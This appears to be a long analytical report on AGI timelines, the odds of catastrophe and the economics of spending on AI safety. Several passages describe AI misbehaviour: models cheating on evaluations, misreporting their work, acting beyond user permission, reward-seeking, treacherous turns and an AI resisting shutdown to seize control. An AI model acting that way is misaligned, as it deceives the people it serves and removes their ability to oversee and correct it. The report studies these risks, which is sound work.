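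The date in a scenario is even less suitable, since it may not be a median. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains that the scenario's timing was close to the year its writers considered most likely. It had also matched Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but his median had moved later by the time they published. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year comes before the median, and that year can easily have a probability of only 10% or 15%.

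Leaving out the chance of "never" inflates the result for everyone. Someone who used the panel's dates without multiplying by 80% would give the 40-year-old a lifetime chance of 72% instead of 57%. Other conditions are easier to overlook, such as whether a forecast allows for a deliberate slowdown. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the forecasters admit that they hadn't been clear about this. Their dates now assume no slowdown, and so does the 35% to 65% chance Lifland and colleagues gave in November that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Nearly all of that chance would count towards a lifetime chance, even for the 70-year-old, who is about 99% likely to live to see such a system if it appears in 2027. But anyone who thinks governments may well force a slowdown would need to reduce the 35% to 65% figure first.

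Forecasters can also correct for unknowns in the wrong direction. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder in *AI 2027* was 2030, later than his model's December 2028, because he expected the model to have flaws. In August he thought 2030 looked like the better estimate, but by November he expected an even harder milestone to arrive in 2027. Allowing for a model's flaws is sensible, but it should usually widen the range of dates at both ends, because flaws can make a model's dates too late as well as too early.

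The remaining error is to move the whole spread of dates after every news story, when the news often bears on only part of it. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) judged that the year's evidence had made full automation of AI research before 2028 less likely. It also described the case for raising the chance by 2033 as reasonable, because the steady growth in time horizons had become easier to trust, but judged that the disappointing evidence weighed at least as much.

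Changes in a forecaster's median also matter less over a lifetime than they seem to. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo kept 2027 as his median year for AGI from 2022 until early 2025, then moved it to 2028. A company with a three-year plan might care a lot about that one-year delay. But the 40-year-old has a 99.8% chance of surviving any one of the next few years, so the delay barely changes her chance of living to see AGI.

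Even a large revision to the forecast has a modest effect at her age. If every date in the panel's forecast moved five years later, her chance would fall from 57% to 53%. The 70-year-old's chance would fall from 26% to 18%, a proportionally much larger drop.

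## How plausible the catastrophe is while it remains unconfirmed

A 57% chance of living to see AGI would be good news for the 40-year-old if AGI turned out to be safe. Its safety is harder to judge than its arrival date. People can check forecasts of the date along the way, as AI passes or fails particular tests, but nobody has yet seen how an AGI behaves. Informed people put the chance of catastrophe anywhere from a fraction of 1% to 95%.

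### The steps from AGI to catastrophe

The usual argument goes like this:

1. A company builds AGI with goals that its makers did not intend.
2. They don't find out, because they can't reliably check what it wants or what it is able to do.
3. They give it a lot of power anyway, because their rivals will if they don't.
4. It uses that power to reach a position from which people can't remove it.

Any of these steps could fail, and this route to catastrophe needs all four.

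Unintended goals are a real possibility because engineers don't write an AI's goals. Bengio explains that they design how it learns, and what it learns is complex and opaque. They reward it for results that look right, so it may learn a goal that only partly matches what they wanted. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on METR's tasks is a small example.

Giving an AI safety rules helps only up to a point. Bengio imagines an AI with a main goal and a safety rule written in ordinary language. If it can easily reach the goal under every reading of the rule, nothing goes wrong. If the two conflict, it has to search for a way to satisfy both, and it will tend to find loopholes, as a company's lawyers do. Legislators can close loopholes after companies find them, but there might not be many chances to do this with a superintelligence.

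An AI with a slightly wrong goal might be only a nuisance, but there is reason to fear worse because some things are useful for almost any goal. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lists staying in operation, acquiring resources and keeping one's present goals among these. An AI told only to cut a company's costs could do so more reliably if nobody could switch it off. This argument describes what a good planner would have reason to do, and a trained system might not plan that way. AI researchers are unsure. In a 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked them how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits by 2043. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait with a median answer below 50%.

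It is difficult to check whether an AI shares its makers' aims, because it can behave well for the wrong reasons. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes a "treacherous turn", in which a system seems to share those aims during training but reveals different priorities once it is in use and capable enough to act on them. To rule this out, people would need to know why an AI does what it does. Only 20% of the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed thought it more likely than not that users in 2028 will be able to know the true reasons for an AI's choices.

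There may also be little time to check whether the danger is real. Bengio points out that an AI as good as the best AI researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of copies, and he thinks going from AGI to superintelligence might then take only months. Most researchers expect it to take longer. The median answer among those surveyed was a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people within two years of beating them at every task, and a 60% chance within thirty years.

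Competition makes rushing more likely at every stage, which is why Grey and Segerie class it as an amplifier of other risks. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was pausing some model work over safety concerns. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough for it to carry on. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and the pause could put them on different release schedules. OpenAI's decision shows that a company can slow down despite commercial pressure, but one that does so alone can't stop a rival from going ahead.

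Misuse is a separate route because a person supplies the harmful goal and the AI may work as designed. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers used a drug-discovery AI to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known. AI could similarly help a small group design a pathogen. Most such attacks, however terrible, would leave survivors who could rebuild, so they wouldn't be catastrophes in the sense used here. A permanent dictatorship maintained with AGI would also fall outside the definition, as long as a human was really in charge.

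Humans could also lose control without an attack or a rebellion. Grey and Segerie describe people who come to depend on AI for one decision after another, until they can no longer do without it. This could happen without any single system misbehaving, and it would be hard to identify the year it became irreversible.

### Why waiting will not settle it

Road safety improved because investigators could study crashes and engineers could build better cars. Grey and Segerie point out that nobody could learn from an existential catastrophe this way. The only conclusive evidence that AGI was deadly would be the deaths, which would come too late for the evidence to be useful. Waiting can still produce evidence, but only indirect evidence.

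Tests can still provide evidence about this worry, even though it can sound as if bad behaviour shows that AI is dangerous and good behaviour shows that it is hiding something. How much a passed test should reassure us depends on how likely a dangerous system would have been to fail it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new system is dangerous, that a safe system would pass the test 95% of the time, and that a dangerous one would pass half the time. After a pass, the chance of danger falls to about 5.5%. If a dangerous system could recognise the test and so also passed 95% of the time, the chance would stay at 10%. More years of good behaviour on tests that a deceptive system could also pass would therefore tell us very little, and we could learn much more from a method that reliably exposed an AI's reasons.

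Smaller disasters might serve as warnings. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in May and June 2026, the LEAP panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70%. Some panelists expected such events to lead to protective rules before anything far worse happened. That is plausible, and a good reason not to assume the worst. But panelists most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, and neither these nor decades without a disaster would be much evidence about whether a superintelligence would try to take control.

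### What people estimate

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of an AI catastrophe. People in the field still exchange estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of doom. Some mean literal extinction and others mean something broader, so an estimate is of little use without knowing what question was asked.

The largest set of answers comes from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, which included three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Asked how likely "future AI advances" were to cause this, 1,321 people gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. When the same question was limited to the next 100 years, 655 people gave a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. Asked how likely human inability to control future advanced AI was to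 cause it, 661 people gave a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%. The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Grace ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

These answers are not fully consistent. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so its probability can't be higher than the total, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Each respondent saw only one of the questions, so none could compare their own answers. A fourth question asked respondents to assume that AI able to beat people at every task will exist, and to divide 100% between kinds of long-run impact. The median for "extremely bad" outcomes, such as extinction, was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. Assuming that such AI arrives should raise the risk, so the lower mean probably reflects the format of the question.

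Estimates of remote dangers can depend heavily on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which changing the question shifted college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI by nearly six orders of magnitude. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, so their estimates may vary less. But only 15% of those invited took part in the 2023 survey, and participants who had thought more about the risks tended to give higher estimates.

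Careful argument hasn't produced agreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, forecasters spent months exchanging reasons and could win prizes for good ones. AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction, or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100, while superforecasters gave 0.38%. The following year, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not, nine of them superforecasters. The worried group's median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

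It isn't obvious whom to believe. Superforecasters are good at questions that resolve within a few years, but they underestimated AI's progress, and many of the tournament's sceptics doubted that very capable AI would arrive in time to do any harm. The experts know the technology, but they may be as self-selected as the AI safety leaders, and they don't necessarily understand the risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety.

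The choice of sample can affect the result more than anything else. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who came to a Harvard event on the subject answered an adapted version of the 5% question, and their average before the event began was 50.5%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models to the researchers' question. These answers add almost no new evidence, because the models learned from what people have written, including these surveys.

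| Who answered | What has to happen | Does the question assume AGI? | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | No | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through inability to control AI | No | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI advances cause it within 100 years | No | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The long-run impact of AI is extremely bad | Yes | 5% |
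| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | No | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | No | 0.38% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | No | 25% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Yes, by 2030 | 10% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | The same | No, slow progress to 2030 | 2% |

LEAP's figures are the newest from a broad panel. In its rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In its slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant by then. The figures cover disasters that kill a tenth of humanity, not all of which are catastrophes as defined here, and they exclude a loss of control that kills no one, which does meet the definition. The fivefold difference between the scenarios' figures may be more useful than either figure. Panelists explained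 it by saying that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

### How AI behaved in 2026

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help but worse in two respects. It wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it continued without asking users for permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

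The episode is good evidence that a model can become more capable and less trustworthy at the same time, even at a company with a strong interest in preventing that. It is much weaker evidence that AI would try to seize power. A model that reports a check it never ran may only have learned that people approve of finished work. Sceptics can take some comfort that OpenAI's tests found the problem and the company gave up a release as a result, though this doesn't show how many problems the tests missed.

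*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026), an experiment by OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, bears more directly on where unintended goals come from. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run and taught each version that its grader, which scores the model's work in training, rewards one behavior while its users or developers want another. Later versions chose the behavior the grader rewards more often. Training of this kind can therefore teach a model to satisfy whatever scores it, at the expense of the people it is supposed to serve.

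That run included no safety training, which companies normally add before release, and the researchers deliberately created the conflict between grader and user, so the result doesn't show how often released models behave this way. Seeking a good score is also very different from seeking to rule the world, but Bengio argues that a capable enough system pursuing a high score could take control of the scoring and would then have a reason to stop people from taking it back. No experiment has shown an AI doing that in earnest.

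The UK AI Security Institute reported in December that leading models are becoming harder to oversee. The year's evidence makes the early steps of the argument more credible, since models do acquire aims nobody intended and sometimes mislead people about their work. It bears much less on the last step, where an AI gains power that people can't take back.

### The sceptics' case

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, grants for the sake of argument that superintelligence is possible and asks how it would kill everyone. According to the paper, one species drives another extinct by competing for the same resources, hunting it or changing its environment. None of these applies to AI at present. People supply its electricity, chips and data centres, so a superintelligence would have reason to preserve people, much as people have reason to preserve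 the plants that make their oxygen. It could do without people only if machines also ran the mines, ships, power stations and chip factories, and robotics is advancing far more slowly than software.

This does make an early extinction unlikely, but only while AI depends on human workers. Bengio expects AGI to speed up robotics, because it could do a robotics researcher's job. Dependence also doesn't prevent a loss of control. An AI that needed human workers could keep them alive and still make every important decision, much as people preserve plants without consulting them. Some of the tournament's forecasters also argued that an AI would find it extremely hard, and barely worthwhile, to hunt down people in remote villages and on small islands. That is a good reason for a low estimate of extinction, but people who survived in those places still wouldn't control humanity's future.

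Richards and colleagues also expect many chances to intervene, because fully automating the economy would be a long process that people could stop at any point. Steven Pinker puts it more briefly: if a doomsday computer would be dangerous, "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues restate the argument in premises. A dangerous superintelligence would have to pass several checkpoints, such as its own construction, the automation of the economy and access to weapons. People can intervene at each one, so they can prevent the disaster.

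In reply, they distinguish the checkpoints before superintelligence from those after it. They argue that after that point, an AI that plans better than anyone could earn money on the markets, persuade people to help it, break into military networks and keep copies of itself in many places before anyone tried to switch it off. This argument depends heavily on how superintelligence is defined. If it means an AI that can outwit everyone at everything, it follows that nobody can stop it. But sceptics doubt that intelligence turns into power so easily, since even a brilliant planner has to wait for someone to build a factory.

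The earlier checkpoints are more promising, provided that people recognise the danger and agree to stop. Swoboda and colleagues were pessimistic because no leading laboratory joined the pause thousands of people called for in 2023. Events in 2026 were a little more encouraging. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company suspended some of its training for two weeks after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It paused some larger training runs for longer while it set stricter safety and security requirements, and restarted one on 28 August. This shows that a company can stop at a checkpoint, although this pause lasted weeks and did not bind other companies.

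Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that people can control AI much as they control other powerful technology, with audits, monitoring, fail-safes and strict limits on what each system may do. They don't think safety has to depend on giving AI perfect values, and they would put many of the defences against misuse outside the model, such as email filters that stop fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them. This is probably the sceptics' most useful argument, because its recommendations would help even if the sceptics were wrong. But ordinary safeguards usually improve through accidents, and someone has to apply them before an AI is dangerous, including to systems that a company uses only internally. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults included going beyond what its users had authorised.

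A related argument blames people instead of machines. AI is dangerous only when someone is careless, gullible or malicious, so society should deal with those failings, which it has reason to do anyway, and needn't spend much on scenarios about superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues answer that if every bad decision counts as human frailty, the argument is true of all technology and says nothing in particular about AI. If only some decisions count, people have to study the scenarios to find out which. (Sceptics also say that such talk distracts from present harms, which is an argument about the cost of concern and not about the size of the danger.)

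Bengio generally answers that nobody, sceptics included, has a method for reliably controlling even today's most advanced AI, and that people should want very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about. He is right that none of these arguments justifies a probability near zero. But the lack of a proof of safety isn't evidence of danger, and it doesn't show whether the conditional risk is 1% or 50%.

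### The risk to one person

The table shows what different answers would mean for the 40-year-old. It multiplies three conditional risks by her lifetime chance of seeing AGI under each of the earlier forecasts. The middle row uses researchers' median answer to the one question that assumed human-level AI. The other two rows roughly represent the views of a firm sceptic and a worried expert.

| Conditional risk | Long forecast (17%) | Panel (57.5%) | Short forecast (82%) |
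|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.09% | 0.29% | 0.41% |
| 5% | 0.9% | 2.9% | 4.1% |
| 20% | 3.4% | 11.5% | 16.4% |

Most people take the risk of dying in a road crash seriously without being frightened of it, so it is a useful comparison. About 40,000 people died on American roads in 2024, or roughly 12 in every 100,000. At that rate, a 40-year-old, who has 41 years left on average, has about a 0.5% chance of dying on the road, or 1 in 200. (Over a whole life it is nearer 1 in 100.) On the panel's forecast, the sceptic's figure is a little over half the 40-year-old's road risk, the middle figure is about six times as high as that risk, and the worried expert's is more than twenty times as high. The two risks are equal when the conditional risk is about 0.9%.

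She can therefore reject most of the published estimates as far too high and still face a risk of the same order as the one she wears a seat belt for. Richards and colleagues compare concern about AI to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss justifies precaution however small its probability. A probability of 1 in 35 is too large for that criticism to apply, though it is fair when the probability is minute.

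The comparison isn't exact, because the road figure comes from counting deaths and the AI figure from multiplying two opinions. She might also survive a loss of control, or die of something else between AGI's arrival and a catastrophe. On the other hand, the calculation applies the same conditional risk to every arrival date. If AGI is more dangerous when it comes early, as LEAP's panelists believe, the arrivals she would live to see are the more dangerous ones.

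The estimate used in this multiplication should be the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives. Most of the survey questions don't assume that it does, so the answers already allow for the chance that it won't. Someone who gives AGI a 60% chance this century, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it comes, should answer 6%. Multiplying that 6% by 60% gives 3.6%, which discounts twice for the possibility of no AGI. Dividing 6% by 60% recovers the conditional risk of 10%, which is the figure to multiply by the chance of AGI within a lifetime.

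The error can be large. After the 2022 tournament, some participants also estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. Some of the rise is because the new question didn't require AI to be the cause. On the panel's forecast, the 40-year-old's risk is about 0.6% using the superforecasters' conditional figure and 3.5% using the experts'. Multiplying the original figures by her lifetime chance would give 0.13% and 1.2%. Someone who did this might conclude from the superforecasters' figure that AI was much less dangerous to her than driving, when their conditional estimate makes the two risks about the same.

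## What ignoring a real danger would cost people alive today

Based on the expert panel's forecast and the AI researchers' median estimate of 5%, the 40-year-old has about a 2.9% chance of living to see AGI that causes a catastrophe. Comparing that risk with the cost of precautions requires a common unit, and economists use money. Governments already put a money value on risk when they decide whether a safer road junction is worth building, though some people find this distasteful.

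Ignoring a real danger harms people only to the extent that precautions would have reduced the risk. If no precaution would have worked, they lose nothing by ignoring it. The loss therefore depends on what a life is worth, how large the risk is and how much of it money can remove.

### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the amount governments use to value small reductions in the risk of death. As Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, researchers estimate it from what people will pay to lower their risk of dying this year by a small amount, often 1 in 10,000. They can ask people directly, or observe what people spend on smoke alarms and how much extra pay they get for dangerous work. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk by 1 in 10,000, they would together pay $10 million to prevent,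 on average, one death among them.

Ten million dollars is a round figure for the value of a statistical life in the United States. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, because prices and incomes have risen.

If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones points out that this is more than a year's US output per person, about $85,000. The sum is more reasonable than it sounds because it pays for decades of remaining life and people could spread it over several years. If the danger will come in the next 10 to 20 years, Jones suggests that spending 5% to 10% of income a year could be appropriate, before accounting for how well the precautions work.

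By the same arithmetic, removing the 40-year-old's 2.9% risk would be worth $290,000 to her, or $29,000 if her risk were the 0.29% that a firm sceptic would give. Both figures are too high, because the catastrophe might come late in her life. Jones values a life in proportion to the years remaining, so a catastrophe when she had 20 years left would count for about half as much. She also can't buy this protection for herself. Anything that makes AGI safer protects her neighbours too, whether or not they pay, so the calculation is mainly useful to governments.

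### Jones's model

Jones imagines a typical person who divides her income between consumption and mitigation, or spending that reduces the risk from AI. The risk comes once, at the end of a period of perhaps ten years. More mitigation leaves her less to enjoy now but gives her a better chance of surviving to enjoy the rest of her life. She should spend more on mitigation until another dollar spent on it would do her only as much good as another dollar of consumption. Jones assumes that companies will develop AI, and a separate 2024 paper addresses how much risk faster growth would justify.

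The condition for the best choice is:

mitigation / consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. Americans each consume about $56,000 a year, so a value of $10 million is about 180 years' worth.

Jones makes a rough estimate from numbers he considers low: an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a value of life of 180 times a year's consumption. Multiplying them gives the share of a year's consumption that each person should spend on reducing the risk, which is 1.8%. The calculation in dollars gives the same answer. Spending 1% more would lower the risk by 0.01% of 1%, or one in a million. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $10 to each person. Each person should therefore spend until a 1% increase would cost $10, which happens at $1,000,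 or 1.8% of a year's consumption.

The full model drops the assumption of fixed effectiveness, so each extra dollar removes less risk than the last. At baseline, the risk is 1% without mitigation, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's US output would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%, according to Jones's August 2025 slides. In Jones's January 2025 draft, the best choice under these assumptions is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, or 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%. The March draft has the same figures and adds more variations.

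| Assumption changed | Best share of output each year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger is 20 years away instead of 10 | 10.2% |
| As many future people count as are alive today | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with assumptions drawn at random, including a risk anywhere from zero to 2%. The best share of output to spend averaged 8.1%, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In 33% of the runs, the best choice was to spend nothing, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. Under the baseline assumptions, spending nothing becomes best if the risk is only 0.1%, or if spending is one-fifth as effective.

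### Ten years of spending counted as one

The large percentages in the drafts are inconsistent with the value of life they assume. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years uses 1.58 years of output, or about $134,000 a person. In the model, that spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, a reduction of 0.33 percentage points is worth $33,000 a person, so people would be paying about four times what the protection was worth to them.

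The cause appears to be that Jones's equation for the best share credits ten years of spending with reducing the risk but counts only one year of lost consumption as the cost. If the cost is counted for all ten years, the best choice at baseline is to spend nothing. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile only when the risk is above about 2.4%. At the AI researchers' 5%, the best share is about 8% of output a year for ten years.

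The random runs have the same problem, so the correct share in which spending nothing is best must be higher than 33%. The rough figure of 1.8% still holds, but as a total for the whole period. Each American would spend $1,000 over the decade, or $100 a year, which is about $34 billion a year for the country.

Jones's published chapter still concludes that most scenarios justify spending at least 1% of output a year on reducing AI risk. In a January 2026 interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford, Jones put that at more than $310 billion and said that the right number was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The claim that spending should be far above current levels is much safer than the 1% figure. It requires only a modest risk and some cheap ways to reduce it, while the 1% figure also requires that additional spending still reduces the risk once the total reaches hundreds of billions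 of dollars.

### From one death in 10,000 to everyone's

A price for avoiding a 1-in-10,000 risk of death may not apply to a risk a hundred times as large. Most Americans could find $1,000 to avoid the smaller risk, but many could not find $100,000 to avoid the larger one, and almost nobody could pay $10 million to escape certain death. The price per unit of risk must therefore fall as the risk grows. Jones allows for some of this by assuming that people value each additional dollar more as they give up more money. In his model, someone who has given up half her consumption values the next dollar four times as highly as before.

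The $10 million figure may also be too low. It covers only a person's own death, and a parent would presumably pay more to prevent an event that would also kill her children. Shulman and Thornley note that American and British authorities have recommended a higher value for deaths from cancer than for accidental ones, because cancer is a worse way to die, and they suggest the same for deaths from nuclear winter and engineered pandemics. And a value for avoiding death doesn't cover a loss of control that leaves everyone alive, which is half of this report's definition of catastrophe.

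Nobody knows how these considerations balance, but Covid-19 shows how people responded to one large, shared risk. Jones estimates that the United States gave up nearly 4% of a year's output, mostly because people limited their own activity, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of the population. AI researchers put the risk from AI considerably higher than 0.3%. At the same rate, a 1% risk from AI would justify giving up about 13% of one year's output, or 1.3% a year for a decade.

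The comparison is suggestive at best. Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that there is little sense that 4% was the right amount. The 0.3% is the share of people who died despite the precautions, but the benefit depends on how many more would have died without them. The deaths were visible within weeks, so people could see what they were protecting themselves from, whereas with AI they would have to pay for protection before anyone had died.

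By the standard method, Americans should have been willing to give up far more during the pandemic than they did. Jones and two colleagues calculated in 2020 that avoiding a 0.44% death rate was worth 28% of a year's output. Either people value their lives at less than the official figure when the risk is large, or giving up more wouldn't have saved many more lives, and we can't tell from the pandemic which is true.

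### The ordinary case for government spending

Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion to Jones with a simpler method. They ask whether a package of precautions against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters would pass the test that American agencies apply to new regulations. They count only catastrophes that kill at least five billion people. Using Toby Ord's estimates, they put an American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe during the next decade at about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

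They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. Five billion deaths are at least five-ninths of the world's population, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
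4. If the whole benefit comes ten years from now, a discount rate of 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

The benefit is well above the cost even though nearly every input is a cautious estimate. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, and their share alone is worth $517 billion. With the inputs Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost. None of these figures include benefits to people in other countries, or the smaller disasters that the same measures would prevent.

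Shulman and Thornley's argument is a weaker case for spending on AI safety in particular than it looks. Most of the money would go to defences against pandemics, such as vaccines, protective equipment and a system that monitors waste water for new pathogens. AI safety and governance would receive at most $10 billion, a fortieth of the total, and Shulman and Thornley don't estimate how much of the reduction in risk would come from that part. Their figure for the whole package, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, is a judgement. They defend it by asking the reader to imagine a thousand worlds that fit what we know about ours, and to consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them.

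### What a billion dollars buys

The least well-supported number in all these calculations is how much the spending reduces the risk. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so spending a billion dollars is worthwhile for their sake alone if it cuts the risk of everyone dying by at least 1 in 3.4 million. The table compares that threshold with the average reduction per billion dollars that each of the two analyses assumes.

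| | Cut in the risk for each $1 billion |
|---|---|
| Jones's baseline, averaged over a full year's output | 1 in 12 million |
| Needed to justify the money at $10 million per American life | 1 in 3.4 million |
| Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumption, for all three dangers | 1 in 400,000 |
| Needed to save lives worldwide for $5,000 each | 1 in 40,000 |

The two assumptions differ by a factor of about 30, and the break-even point lies between them. Scale may explain part of the difference. Jones considers spending $31 trillion on the problem, and the first few billion, which could pay for the most promising research and the most obvious tests, should do far more good per dollar than the last few trillion. This reasoning makes it likely that some extra spending would at least break even, though it doesn't rest on a measurement.

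More elaborate models still rely on guesses. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that shifts computing power from its customers to safety research, mostly early on. In one version, the chance of catastrophe falls from 25% to 14%. But the size of that drop depends on how effective Gan assumed safety research to be, and nobody has observed how effective it is.

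Spending on AI safety could even make the danger worse. People who work in the field often accuse one another of having done this, for instance by helping to start companies that now race each other. A government suddenly given $100 billion to spend might repeat the mistake on a larger scale. This is a good reason to increase spending gradually and to favour work whose results outsiders can check.

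The last row of the table comes from a different objection. Impatient_Longtermist (2025) raised it in a comment on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (more than a thousandfold), a forum post about Jones's paper. The comment pointed out that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000. That is 2,000 times less than $10 million, so the same money would apparently save far more lives, with much more certainty, if spent on health.

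The objection compares a value with a cost. Ten million dollars is the most it would be worth paying to save an American life, while $5,000 is what it costs to save a life in a poor country. That $5,000 should be compared with the cost of saving a life through AI safety. If the $400 billion package works as Shulman and Thornley cautiously assume, it would save five million lives worldwide on average, at $80,000 each. With the effect they think more likely, the cost would be $16,000 each. Health charities would still save lives for less money, but by a factor of 3 to 16 instead of 2,000.

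The objection therefore has some force for a donor who wants to save the most people now living. A billion dollars for AI safety would have to cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 40,000 to do as well, and the donor could reasonably doubt that it would. The objection has less force for a government. Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones follows the practice of American agencies, which count American lives and already approve rules that cost millions of dollars for each life saved. It is hard to see why AI safety should have to meet a stricter standard than road safety does.

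### What people spend now

Spending on AI safety is small but growing fast. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites Ord's estimate that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. Impatient_Longtermist put the total for 2024 at just over $100 million. The grantmakers listed in the *AI safety funder bulletin* in the summer of 2026 gave roughly $550 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. More than half of that comes from one foundation, Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy.

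These totals are best guesses and count some grants twice. They also depend on what qualifies as AI safety. Using a stricter definition, PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, counted $0.22 billion for 2025. The bulletin, however, leaves out spending by governments and AI companies. The companies' share is hard to establish, though Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimated that the people who work on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

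| | Amount a year |
|---|---|
| AI safety grants, 2025 | $0.55 billion |
| AI safety grants expected, 2026 | $1.8 billion |
| Jones's rough figure for the United States, spread over ten years | $34 billion |
| US private investment in AI, 2025 | $286 billion |
| 1% of US output | $310 billion |

The investment figure comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) and is about 500 times what the grantmakers gave in the same year. Even the lower of Jones's two figures, which covers only the United States, is 19 times what the grantmakers expect to give in 2026. Companies would have to spend a very large amount to close that gap.

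Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes if Anthropic and OpenAI go public as planned. Stan notes that this would, awkwardly, make independent scrutiny of AI companies depend on how highly investors value them.

The AI safety field might not be able to use the money at once. In PierreChuzeville's main scenario, the funding available jumps to $6.8 billion a year in 2028, but the field can responsibly spend only $0.9 billion that year and doesn't catch up until 2033. The scenario depends on guesses about share prices and donors' intentions.

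## What unwarranted alarm would cost

If people took a false danger seriously, the money spent on safety research would probably be the smallest part of their loss. If AGI would be safe with ordinary care, the larger loss would come from delaying it and whatever medicine and wealth it could bring. That loss is easy to overlook because nobody can identify the patient who died in 2045 for lack of a drug that AI would have discovered in 2040 had it not been delayed.

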